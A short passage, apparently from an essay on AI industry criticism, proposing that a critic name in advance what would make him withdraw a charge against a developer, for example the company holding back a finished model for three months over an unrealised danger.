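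He can avoid this by doing what he asks of developers and stating in advance what would change his mind. For example, he might write that he will withdraw the charge against a company if it holds back a finished model for three months over a danger that has not yet caused an accident, while its rivals release theirs. If the company does so, he should not look for a technique of neutralization that covers it.
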